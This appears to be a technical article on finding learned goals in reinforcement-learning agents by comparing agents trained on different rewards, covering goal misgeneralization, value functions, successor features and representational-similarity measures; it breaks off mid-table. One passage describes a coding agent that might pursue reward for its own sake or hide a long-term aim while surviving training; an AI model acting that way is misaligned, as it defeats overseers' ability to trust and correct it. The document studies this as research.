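# Comparing agents trained on different rewards to find where their goals are represented

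## The subtraction strategy and its assumptions

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by giving it a numerical reward that depends on what it does. The agent is usually a neural network, and after training it often behaves as though it had a goal. No programmer writes that goal into the network, and nobody has a reliable way to read it off the network's many internal numbers. One way to look for it, the subtraction strategy, is to train several agents in the same environment, each on a different reward, and compare their internals. Whatever the agents share is presumably knowledge of the environment, which leaves the differences between them as candidates for the goal.

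Suppose two agents are trained in the same maze, which contains a key and a door that opens without the key. One agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the key, the other receives a reward of 1 for reaching the door, and a run ends when the agent receives its reward. Both agents need information about the walls, but only one has the key as its goal, in whatever sense a network can have a goal. If the two networks contain the same information about the walls, an observer could set that information aside and search the rest for something about the key in one network and something about the door in the other.

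### The terms, in one maze

The environment is the maze and its rules, that is, which squares are open and where each move leads. A state is the positions of the agent, key, door and walls at a given moment. The reward function assigns a number to each step from one state to the next. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines the environment without a reward and attaches the reward function separately, to allow for several goals in one fixed environment. A trained network need not represent the environment and the goal separately, even though the formal definition does.

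A policy, written π, is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each state. The value function gives the total reward to expect from a state onward under that policy, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

Here R is the reward function, s and a are the state and action at step t, the sum starts from state s, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent stands four moves from the key and ten from the door. The key agent gets its reward on the fourth move, so its best policy has a value of 0.9³, about 0.73. The door agent's best policy from the same square has a value of 0.9⁹, about 0.39. Any part of the network that computes value will therefore differ between the two agents almost everywhere in the maze, even though the walls are identical.

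A network processes its input in layers of units, and each unit outputs a number called its activation. Recording one layer of 256 units while the network sees 500 pictures of the maze gives a matrix of 500 rows and 256 columns, which is the layer's representation. If both agents see the same pictures, the rows of their matrices correspond, but the columns don't, because unit 17 in one network has no particular relation to unit 17 in another that started from different random weights. Researchers can therefore seldom subtract one matrix directly from the other. They first have to match the two matrices, and the residue is the part of one agent's representation that has no counterpart in the others.

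The two remaining terms are looser. An agent's world model is the information inside it about the state of the environment and how actions change that state; it need not be a separate simulator. The learned goal is whatever inside a trained agent determines which outcomes its behaviour is directed at, if such a thing exists. It differs from the reward function, which is outside the agent and is used to train it. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, distinguish a goal from a habit by whether it combines with new knowledge to produce new behaviour. Psychologists test for this by moving the water in a rat's maze. If the rat soon stops running to the old spot, that is evidence of a goal, while continuing to run there suggests a habit.

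### Why look inside at all

An agent's behaviour in training can fit several goals equally well. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and navigated competently to the corner. This is called goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent in new situations competently pursues a goal other than the one its reward was meant to teach. The reward was correct throughout, but the cheese and the corner were in the same place in every training maze.

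Abdel Sadek and colleagues made the condition exact. They call a maze non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the substitute goal is also optimal for the true one. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. A policy that always heads for the corner then falls at most 0.01 short of the optimal expected return, so training that stops anywhere within 0.01 of the optimum could produce that policy. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, not that it is likely. In CoinRun, a platform game where the coin is normally at the right-hand end of each level, Langosco and colleagues' agent learned to run right and ignore the coin, but placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced this problem.

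The same ambiguity worries people who study more capable systems. The forum post *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers a coding agent whose training rewards it for passing tests and for getting high scores from a scoring model. An agent would do well in this training if it sought reward for its own sake, if it had some unrelated long-term aim and treated surviving training as a means to it, or if it had a bundle of narrow drives that happened to add up to high reward. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that these motivations can produce the same behaviour in training and very different behaviour after release.

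Even knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict its behaviour in a new setting. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that the agent acts optimally on an internal world model and that the observer can see the quantity it maximises. In the paper's example, a medical system has correctly learned the effect of every treatment, but must then treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure. Two different internal models fit every earlier observation but favour opposite treatments for these patients, so watching the system in its old setting cannot reveal which treatment it will choose.

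In a toy maze, an easy way to test whether an agent is pursuing a key is to move the key and watch where the agent goes. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, accept that such experiments can identify a goal in principle. The agent must see the whole state, act optimally and generalise perfectly, and the observer must be free to redesign the environment. They doubt that these conditions hold for agents built on language models. A weak agent may miss its goal for lack of skill, and an agent with an unwanted goal may behave well for as long as doing so serves that goal.

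### Four premises

The strategy rests on four claims:

1. Agents in one environment learn matching world-model features, whatever their reward.
2. The reward caused whatever still differs between them.
3. The reward-caused difference is the learned goal, and not merely the policy, the values or the perception.
4. Available methods can find that difference.

Each premise can fail separately, and one failure is enough to break the step from residue to goal.

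All four assumptions look natural for an agent that plans with two parts, one that predicts what its actions will do and one that scores the results. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses such an agent to explain why goal misgeneralization differs from incompetence. If the scoring part is biased, improving the predicting part only makes the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal. Changing the reward should change such an agent's scoring part and leave its predictions the same. But many agents, including the ones Langosco and colleagues trained, learn a policy directly from images and have no such division built in.

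The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that networks trained on different data and objectives converge on a shared representation of the world, which suggests that two agents in one maze might learn the same things about it. But while both agents need to represent the walls, only one needs the key's position, and the door agent can discard it without losing anything. Abel and Ho give the example of a person planning a drive through a familiar town, who can leave out every bike path without changing the route. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, go further and propose that goals determine what counts as a state. For example, someone crossing a road needs to represent the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi needs to represent which cars are free. Their theory is mainly about living creatures, and they allow that a fixed, goal-free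 description of the state may be good enough for artificial systems with well-defined tasks. If the theory does hold for a trained network, though, the network's goal will be spread through its world model, and removing what it shares with other agents will remove part of the goal.

Two key agents trained on the same reward will also end up with different networks if they start from different random weights. The size of that difference is the seed baseline, and a difference between a key agent and a door agent means little unless it is larger than this baseline. Even a larger difference may be an indirect effect of the reward, since the key agent spends its training near the key and the door agent near the door, so each sees more of that part of the maze.

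The strategy depends most on the third premise. Suppose the residue contains a unit that tracks the key's position. The unit could be part of whatever drives the agent to the key, or it could be perceptual, recording where the key is for other parts of the network to use. Finding the unit in one agent but not the other is consistent with both explanations.

Values are no safer a guide. If one agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a key and another gets 1, the first agent's value function is ten times larger, but the best policy is the same. Abel and Ho describe rewards and values as notation whose meaning lies in the ordering of policies they express, so two reward functions that order policies the same way express the same goal. Comparing these two agents would make a good control experiment, because it could leave a residue caused by the difference in reward even though their goals are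 the same.

The policy and value estimate can even reflect different goals within one agent. The CoinRun agent, which was rewarded for reaching a coin, had one network output that chose actions and another that estimated value. Langosco and colleagues found that the value estimate was high at the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible, and highest just before the end wall. When they made the wall permeable, an agent following its own value estimate would have stopped there, but this one ran through the wall in all 114 trials. It is hard to say whether a successful subtraction should return the goal reflected in the value estimate, reaching the wall, or the one reflected in the policy, moving right.

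There may also be no single representation of the goal to find. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats a "motivation" only as a way to predict what an AI will do, and does not claim that any part of the network corresponds to it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that a goal need not lie wholly inside the agent. In their example, a mouse reliably finds cheese while searching only for something yellow. The mouse's surroundings make this a search for cheese, so a perfect reading of its internals would reveal only a search for something yellow.

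Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that the available tools could find a goal if it were there, because different networks can pursue the same goal through different internal mechanisms. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained another classifier to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. It did no better than chance. However, the networks were supervised classifiers rather than reward-trained agents, the test used weights rather than activations, and Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the classifier's own biases may explain the failure. The result is evidence against one crude method of reading networks more than against learned goals. The post *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* examined a closer case, a maze agent with several targets. The agent marked regions of interest with strongly negative activations,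 which became much more positive as it collected the objects. It did not develop specialised channels (the feature maps of an image-processing network) for selecting its targets. A search for a feature dedicated to keys could find nothing in such a network, even though the agent plainly heads for keys.

### Three ways to set up the comparison

The most direct design trains each agent from scratch on its own reward, using the same environment, network architecture and training procedure. With some care, the random starting weights can also be the same. The experience each agent gathers and the order of its units can still differ, so the design depends heavily on the matching step and on a good seed baseline. Its advantage is that neither agent inherits anything from the other, so both learned whatever they share.

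A second design trains one agent on the key, copies it, and continues training the copy on the door. Unit 17 in the copy began as unit 17 in the original, so one network's weights can be subtracted directly from the other's. A 2023 forum proposal for isolating an agent's objective by retraining relied on this set-up. With this design, agreement between the two networks is weaker evidence that agents converge, because the copy started with the original's map of the walls. The copy has also trained for longer and may still contain remnants of the key goal.

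The remaining design uses a single network that takes the goal as an input. In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), each goal has its own reward function and stays the same for a whole episode, and the policy receives the goal together with the state at every step. The survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) notes that one could instead learn a separate value function for each goal, which is close to training agents from scratch. When the goal is an input, the network has the same weights for every goal. An experimenter can therefore show it the same state twice, once with "key" as the goal and once with "door", and subtract the activations unit by unit without needing a seed baseline.

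Experimenters often know in advance where a network encodes its goal. *DAGR* (2026) describes a common architecture in which one part of the network encodes the state, another encodes the goal, and the two encodings are combined only to compute actions and values. The goal's encoding is therefore the same in every state, and researchers could test a comparison method by checking whether it finds that encoding. *DAGR* itself replaces the fixed encoding with one that depends on the current state, so the goal is no longer cleanly separated from the state.

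However, this design finds the network's encoding of an instruction, and an agent trained on one reward receives no instruction. Other things can also steer the network. Arghal and colleagues told a language model to reach a goal square in small grid mazes, some of which contained a key that opened nothing. The model reached the square in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Subtracting one instruction from another would cancel a tendency like this, because it is present under both.

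## What theory predicts agents will share

Subtraction would work exactly on one well-understood kind of controller. In linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, each new state is a linear function of the last state and the action, plus Gaussian noise. The controller receives only a noisy reading of the state, and its reward falls with the square of the state and of the action. The best possible controller combines an estimator, which tracks the state, with a feedback rule, which multiplies the estimate by a fixed gain to get the action.

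Take a boat that should stay on the centre line of a channel. Its distance from the line is x, it corrects itself by u at each step, and a current adds random drift w. The boat's sonar gives a reading y with random error v:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = x_t + v_t$$

Each step costs x² + ru², where r is the price of fuel. The estimator predicts the boat's new position from its old estimate and its last correction, then moves a fraction L of the way from that prediction to the new reading. L depends on the dynamics and the noise, but not on the cost. If the variance of the sonar error is 12 times that of the drift, L is 0.25 for any r. The correction is −K times the estimate, and K does depend on the cost, falling from 0.5 when r is 2 to 0.2 when r is 20.

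Comparing the two boats part by part would reveal identical estimators but different values of K. K depends on both the price of fuel and how the boat responds to its own corrections, so working out the price from K requires knowing the boat's dynamics. In this case, the price is r = (1 − K)/K², which gives 2 and 20 for the two boats.

Nothing forces a trained network to keep the two parts separate. A network could steer either boat perfectly while storing only its last correction:

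$$u_t = (1-L)(1-K)\,u_{t-1} - KL\,y_t$$

The two weights are 0.375 and −0.125 for cheap fuel, and 0.6 and −0.05 for expensive fuel. The boats have no weight in common, and neither uses 0.25. The state estimate is still present, because the stored correction is the estimate times −K. A comparison that ignored scale would therefore find it, though a comparison of weights would not.

### Reward enters the value function twice

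Many reinforcement-learning agents learn a value function, and there the separation fails in a more basic way. For a finite set of states and a fixed policy, the value function has a closed form, which Tang and Munos (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning*, take as their starting point:

$$V = (I - \gamma P)^{-1}R = R + \gamma PR + \gamma^2P^2R + \dots$$

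R lists the expected immediate reward in each state, I is the identity matrix, and P gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one step. P looks like a description of the environment, but it describes the environment as this agent moves through it. Each entry averages over the agent's own choices:

$$P(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,p(s' \mid s,a)$$

Only p, the probability of reaching s′ after taking action a in s, depends solely on the environment. Reward therefore affects values directly through R and indirectly through the policy, which P depends on.

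A corridor of three squares illustrates the second route. The key is on the left square and the door is on the right one. Each agent walks to its target and stays there, collecting reward at every step. Each entry of the matrix (I − γP)⁻¹ is the expected number of visits to one state when starting from another, with later visits counting for less. If γ is 0.9 and the key agent starts in the middle, its discounted visits are 9 to the key square, 1 to the middle and 0 to the door. The door agent's are 0, 1 and 9. These visit counts differ between the agents as much as they can, but because they don't include reward, a researcher could easily take a unit that encodes them for part of a world model.

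Agents are most likely to share p, the part of their world model that describes the effect of each action in each state. But an agent that only needs the value of its own policy can do without p, because it never has to predict the result of an action it doesn't take.

### What a single reward allows an agent to forget

The agents may also differ in how much of the environment they represent. A state abstraction is a function φ that maps several states to one, so that an agent using it treats them alike. Lehnert, Littman and Frank (2020), in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*, distinguish two kinds. A reward-maximising abstraction keeps enough information to find the best policy for one task. A reward-predictive abstraction keeps enough to forecast the rewards that any sequence of actions would bring:

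$$\mathbb{E}[R_1,\dots,R_t \mid s, a_1,\dots,a_t] = \mathbb{E}[R_1,\dots,R_t \mid \phi(s), a_1,\dots,a_t]$$

*Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (Hlynsson and Wiskott, 2021) gives a simple version of the standard example. An agent starts on a random square of a 3×3 grid and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the right-hand column, which ends the run. Moving right is the best action on every square, so a reward-maximising abstraction can merge all nine squares into one, discarding the agent's position. A reward-predictive abstraction merges the rows but keeps the three columns separate, because the number of steps to the reward depends on the column.

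If the reward then moves to the middle column, the agent has to go right from the left-hand column and left from the right-hand one. The three-column code is still good enough, but the one-state code is useless because it represents both sides of the goal identically.

Suppose two agents learn these two tasks separately, and each ends up with the smallest code that supports its best policy. The middle-column agent represents its column, and the right-column agent represents nothing. Subtracting one code from the other leaves column position. An observer following the strategy would label this a candidate for the goal, although it is a fact about the world. The right-column agent's goal would lie entirely in the rule "always move right" and would not show up in its code.

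Agents trained in practice need not compress this far. A code that keeps all nine squares distinct is both reward-maximising and reward-predictive, as Lehnert and colleagues note, so the theory gives the minimum an agent must keep but not how much more it will keep. The reward-predictive code also depends on which rewards are chosen. It drops the rows only because neither reward depends on them, and it would be useless for a reward in the top row.

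The result extends beyond the grid. Lehnert and colleagues enumerated every possible abstraction of a set of nine-state tasks, scored each abstraction on one task, and tested the best 5% on the other tasks. They did this for column worlds, for random tasks with a common hidden structure, and for small mazes with varying walls and goals. In all three, abstractions chosen for how well they predicted reward sequences led to more reward on new tasks than abstractions chosen for how much reward they produced on the original task.

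A code built to predict values has a similar weakness. Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a value-predictive code and a reward-predictive code on a 100-square grid, then reused both unchanged on a second grid with different rewards and barriers. Values fall with distance from a reward, so a value-predictive code tends to merge squares that are equally far from one, even if they are in opposite corners. On the second grid, those corners needed different actions. An agent using the value-predictive code almost never found a good policy, and its failed runs reached the 5,000-step limit, while a good policy needed at most 22 steps. An agent using the reward-predictive code often succeeded, and did so with less data than an agent that learned the second grid without any abstraction.

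This is negative transfer, where reusing old knowledge is worse than starting afresh. The reward-predictive code can cause it too. Lehnert and Littman also built a combination lock with three five-digit dials, giving 125 states. In the training lock, the right-hand dial spun at random and had no effect on reward, so the learned code left it out, reducing the 125 states to 25. That code sped up learning on a new lock with a different combination and a left-hand dial that turned the other way. But on a lock where the right-hand dial mattered and the middle one spun at random, it did worse than no abstraction.

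All of these were small tasks with explicit tables of states, and the researchers deliberately held the codes fixed. A deep network has far more capacity to keep information it doesn't need, and how much it keeps has to be tested experimentally in trained agents.

### Training on many random rewards

Abstractions show what information an agent can do without. Another body of theory describes how an agent's features change during temporal-difference learning, in which the agent repeatedly moves its value estimate for a state towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. In the usual simplified model, the value estimates are V = Φw. The matrix Φ has one row per state and one column per feature, like the outputs of a network's last hidden layer, and w holds the output weights.

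An agent trained on a single reward needs only one feature to predict value. Tang and Munos give the example of a feature that equals the value function, with an output weight of 1. The prediction error is zero, but the feature is specialised to that reward and doesn't capture general information about P.

The picture changes when one set of features has to support value estimates for many random rewards at once. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, proved that under certain conditions the features then converge to

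$$\Phi_\infty = (I - \gamma P)^{-1}Z$$

where Z is a matrix of random noise that comes from the random rewards. Multiplying by (I − γP)⁻¹ replaces the noise at each state with a discounted sum of the noise along the agent's future path. States with similar futures get similar numbers. If the environment is two rooms with a narrow doorway between them, small differences within a room mostly average out, and a typical feature is high in one room and low in the other. In general, the features vary most along the leading singular vectors of (I − γP)⁻¹, which are the main directions of the transition structure. The individual rewards average away.

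This result is encouraging for the subtraction strategy, but it relies on strong assumptions: the policy never changes, the output weights stay frozen at their random starting values, and the number of rewards goes to infinity. The frozen weights matter. Lyle and Rowland tested a related set-up, with many separate estimates of the same value function, in a grid of four rooms. When they let the output weights change, one feature at first resembled a smooth map of the rooms but later settled on a jagged pattern that their theory for frozen weights did not predict.

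Tang and Munos avoid freezing the output weights. Instead they assume that the weights adapt so much faster than the features that they are always the best weights for the current features. They also need P to be symmetric, so that moving from one state to another is as likely as moving back, and they need the rewards to satisfy RRᵀ = I, where R now has one column for each reward. Under these conditions the quantity

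$$f(\Phi) = \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Phi^{\top}(I - \gamma P)^{-1}\Phi\right)$$

never falls during training. If the features start out perpendicular and of unit length, they stay that way, and training becomes a gradual search for the top eigenvectors of (I − γP)⁻¹, much like principal component analysis.

The condition RRᵀ = I requires at least as many rewards as there are states, and random rewards meet it, up to a constant factor, only as their number grows without limit. In simulations, however, eight random rewards were enough to give good features in environments with 30 states. Tang and Munos generated 100 such environments at random, most of which would have broken the symmetry assumption, and trained two features on one, two, four or eight random rewards. The features captured more of the transition structure as the number of rewards increased.

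An agent with a single reward gets no such guarantee. Tang and Munos say this is true even for symmetric P, and suggest that the reward may keep the features from capturing only the transitions. Rare rewards can make the outcome worse. Lyle and Rowland point out that the agent may then learn to predict values near zero by shrinking its output weights, and once those are tiny the features practically stop changing. They also prove that a value estimate learned this way picks up some transition structure even without any reward, because its remaining error gradually lines up with the leading eigenvector of P. But that eigenvector gives every state the same number, so it carries no information about the layout of the maze.

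Another obstacle to applying these results to the key and door agents is that the theorems describe one network with many rewards and one policy, while the strategy compares several networks with one reward and one policy each. Since P depends on the policy, even two networks trained on the same thousand random rewards would converge on different main directions if one kept walking to the key and the other to the door. The theory suggests a remedy: give every agent the same large set of extra prediction tasks under a common policy. But that would create the shared representation by design, so agreement between the agents would be weak evidence about whether agents converge without those tasks.

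### Successor features separate reward by design

One family of methods builds the separation into the agent. Suppose that the expected reward for taking action a in state s is a weighted sum of known features, ξ(s,a)·w. The value of taking that action and then following policy π, written Q, then splits into two factors:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)\cdot w, \qquad \psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,\xi(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

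The successor features ψ give how much of each feature the agent can expect to encounter, starting from state s and action a. The vector w gives the weight of each feature in the reward. Lehnert and Littman's short derivation of the factorisation substitutes ξ·w for the reward in the definition of Q and takes w out of the sum.

In the three-square corridor, let one feature be 1 on the key square and the other be 1 on the door square. The key agent has w = (1, 0) and the door agent has w = (0, 1). An observer who could read w would know each agent's reward function from two numbers. If the agents pursued the rewards they were trained on, this would be the clearest answer the strategy could give.

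But ψ still depends on the policy, as the superscript shows. When each agent steps from the middle square towards its target, the key agent's successor features are (9, 0) and the door agent's are (0, 9). So ψ, the half of the factorisation that should describe the world, differs completely between the two agents, for the same reason that (I − γP)⁻¹ did. Lehnert and colleagues plotted successor features for two small grids with different optimal policies and found that an agent moving from one grid to the other would have to relearn its successor features.

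The dependence on policy is avoidable. Lehnert and Littman propose a model that computes successor features for a policy of random moves and learns a code φ from which it can predict them. If the code also predicts immediate rewards accurately, it can be used to predict the value of every policy defined on it, including the best one. Two agents built this way could share far more. An ordinary network has no such constraint and needn't contain anything like w. Even if two networks both contained a ψ and a w, training could rotate the features in one and rotate its w to compensate, leaving every value unchanged. An observer would have to match up the features before comparing the goals.

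The features also limit which rewards w can express. When a reward isn't an exact weighted sum of the features, the method projects it onto them and acts on the result. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, proved that this is the best approach on average if rewards are white noise, meaning that each state's reward is independent of the others. It is not generally the best when the task is to reach a single goal state, such as the location of a key. Ollivier also notes that the best features depend on the environment's dynamics even when the assumed rewards contain no information about them. This agrees with the results on random rewards, where features encode transition structure because they must serve many tasks.

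### Agents that pursue many goals

The most general result of this kind assumes almost nothing about how the agent works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that is given a goal and picks actions to achieve it. The environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and the agent can see every state and reach any state from any other. A goal is a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest list. For every goal of depth at most n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

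Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of any such agent determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability p in the environment, with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition that happens half the time, the behavior of a perfect agent with goals of depth 51 determines the transition's probability to within 0.1. The behavior of an agent that succeeds only half as often as possible gives the same precision with goals of depth 101. So even a fairly unreliable agent must contain accurate information about its environment if its goals are deep enough. Relative to a transition's probability, the bound is looser when the transition is rare, and an imperfect agent may contain little information about rare transitions.

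The proof extracts the probabilities by offering the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a square in the maze is slippery and "right" works with an unknown probability. The agent must try the move ten times, returning to the square after each attempt, and it can bet on either at most r successes or more than r. When r is 0, a competent agent bets on more than r. As the experimenter raises r, the agent eventually switches to the other bet, and its actions reveal the switch. If it switches at r = 7, then seven or fewer successes must be more likely than not while six or fewer are not, which puts the probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. More attempts make the range narrower. The experimenter needs only the agent's policy, not its activations.

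At depth one the formula divides by zero, so it gives no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues show separately that no proof could give one for an agent whose goals all concern the very next step. Such an agent only has to identify the action most likely to reach the target. It will move right whether "right" works 30% or 90% of the time, as long as every other action is worse, so we cannot infer that probability from its behaviour. The agent could still have learned the probability, although its task doesn't require it.

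The result seems to hold even for agents that don't meet the theorem's conditions. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely on some goals at every depth, so the theoretical bound was useless. A simplified version of their procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

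This theorem is the best theoretical support for the claim that agents share a world model, but it applies most directly to a single network that takes its goal as an input. Two such networks, if competent enough, would have to contain the same transition probabilities to within the error bound. The theorem does not cover an agent trained only on a reward for reaching a key. That agent may be excellent at reaching the key and still contain no information about a corridor it never uses.

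The theorem also covers only what information a policy contains, not how the network stores it. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Because the activations produce the policy, the information must be somewhere in the network, but two networks could store the same probabilities in completely different forms. Comparing their activations might then reveal little in common.

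Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older problems. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a world model. Their procedure recovers the world model from a policy and a goal. Of the three, inverse reinforcement learning is closest to the aim of the subtraction strategy. Its known limit is that the best policy in one environment doesn't fully determine the reward, however good the world model. The agents with rewards of 10 and 1 for the same key are an example.

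## How similarity between representations is measured

Two agents can contain the same information about a maze without sharing a single unit, because some changes to a network's units and weights don't affect its output. Swapping two units along with their connections is one such change. Another is doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights, since a ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) lists two more: replacing a unit with two copies that each have half the outgoing weight, and adding a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero.

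A network can also blend its units. If X is a layer's matrix of activations and W holds the weights that follow it, then for any invertible matrix A

$$(XA)(A^{-1}W) = XW$$

If a layer's activations X are replaced by XA, and the weights W that follow by A⁻¹W, where A is an invertible matrix, the next layer receives the same input, although each unit may now be a mixture of all the old ones. There is no reason to expect two training runs that start from different random weights to arrive at the same mixture. Wijmans, Straub and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Visual Representations in Embodied Navigation Tasks*, point out that a plain distance between two such networks' activations can be large even if the networks compute almost the same function.

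Similarity measures ignore certain transformations of the representations they compare. A measure that ignores too few makes equivalent networks look different, while one that ignores too many hides real differences, possibly including the difference in goals.

### The measures and what they ignore

In the formulas below, X and Y hold the activations of two networks for the same n inputs, with one column per unit and a mean of zero in every column.

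Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the first network's units and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible. It then repeats the search, each time requiring the new sums to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones:

$$\rho_i = \max_{w_i,\,v_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw_i,\ Yv_i)$$

The usual summary is the mean of the ρ values. Any invertible linear transformation of either network's activations leaves this mean unchanged, because new weights w and v can undo the transformation. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) found two problems with this invariance, even though the blending argument seems to call for it. They proved that a measure with this invariance cannot distinguish between layers that have at least as many units as there are inputs. With 256 units and 200 pictures, CCA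 would normally give any two layers a perfect score. The measure also ignores how much the activations vary along each direction. That variation carries information, since networks trained from different seeds tend to develop similar large principal components (the directions of greatest variance).

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, noticed that many canonical directions keep changing long after a network's performance has levelled off, and took these directions to be mostly noise. Their projection-weighted version (PWCCA) gives them less weight:

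$$\mathrm{PWCCA} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j\rangle|$$

Here hᵢ is the sum Xwᵢ scaled to unit length, and xⱼ is the column of activations for unit j of the first network. A direction gets more weight if it accounts for more of that network's activity. An invertible linear transformation of Y still leaves the score unchanged. But because the weights come from X's units, the score can change if X is transformed this way or if the two networks are swapped.

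Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks, first asks how similar each pair of inputs is within each network and then compares the two patterns. Its linear form is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotating or reflecting a layer, or scaling all of it by the same factor, leaves the score unchanged, but stretching a single direction does not. Kornblith and colleagues also rewrote the formula in terms of principal components. If the components of X have directions uᵢ and variances λᵢ, and those of Y have directions vⱼ and variances μⱼ, then

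$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}$$

Agreement between two large components therefore counts for far more than agreement between two small ones.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. A researcher chooses a measure of dissimilarity, such as the distance between two activation patterns, and applies it to every pair of inputs in each network. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists:

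$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y) = \rho_{\text{Spearman}}\big(D_X,\ D_Y\big)$$

D_X and D_Y are the lists of dissimilarities. RSA compares only how the pairs rank in each list, so changes that preserve the rankings don't affect the result. If the dissimilarity is ordinary distance, these changes include rotation and uniform scaling.

Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over:

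$$d^2(X,Y) = \min_{Q^{\top}Q = I}\|X - YQ\|_F^2 = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\|X^{\top}Y\|_*$$

The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Researchers usually scale both matrices to unit size first, so that uniform scaling doesn't matter. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, use a version that runs from 0 to 1, called angular Procrustes. It depends on the normalised Bures similarity (NBS):

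$$\mathrm{NBS} = \frac{\|X^{\top}Y\|_*}{\|X\|_F\,\|Y\|_F}, \qquad \text{angular Procrustes} = 1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\arccos(\mathrm{NBS})$$

The mutual nearest-neighbour score looks only at small neighbourhoods. For each input i, let N_X(i) be the k inputs whose activations are closest to it in the first network, and N_Y(i) the same for the second. The score is the average overlap:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

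It ignores every change that leaves these sets intact, including curved distortions that no linear transformation could undo.

### Opposite goals, nearly identical scores

In a corridor of five cells, agent A is rewarded for reaching the left end and agent B for reaching the right end. Each agent has one unit that outputs the value of the current cell, which is 0.9 to the power of the distance to the agent's goal. From left to right, A's unit outputs 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and 0.656, and B's outputs the same numbers in reverse.

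Both units average 0.819. Subtracting this leaves 0.181, 0.081, −0.009, −0.090 and −0.163 for A, and the reverse for B. The squares of these deviations add up to 0.07404 for each agent. Multiplying A's deviation by B's in each cell and adding the results gives −0.07347. The correlation is therefore −0.07347 / 0.07404, or about −0.992. With one unit per agent, each matrix product in the CKA formula is a single number:

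$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{(-0.07347)^2}{0.07404 \times 0.07404} \approx 0.985$$

The agents are almost identical by this score, although they walk in opposite directions from every interior cell. The score captures information they do share, because both units encode position almost linearly. But the agents differ in which direction value rises along the corridor, which is the whole goal in this example, and the score doesn't reflect this difference because squaring removes the sign.

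The other measures do little better. The RSA figure here uses the absolute difference in value as the dissimilarity.

| Measure | Changes it ignores | Score for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | Any invertible linear transformation of X or Y | 0.992 |
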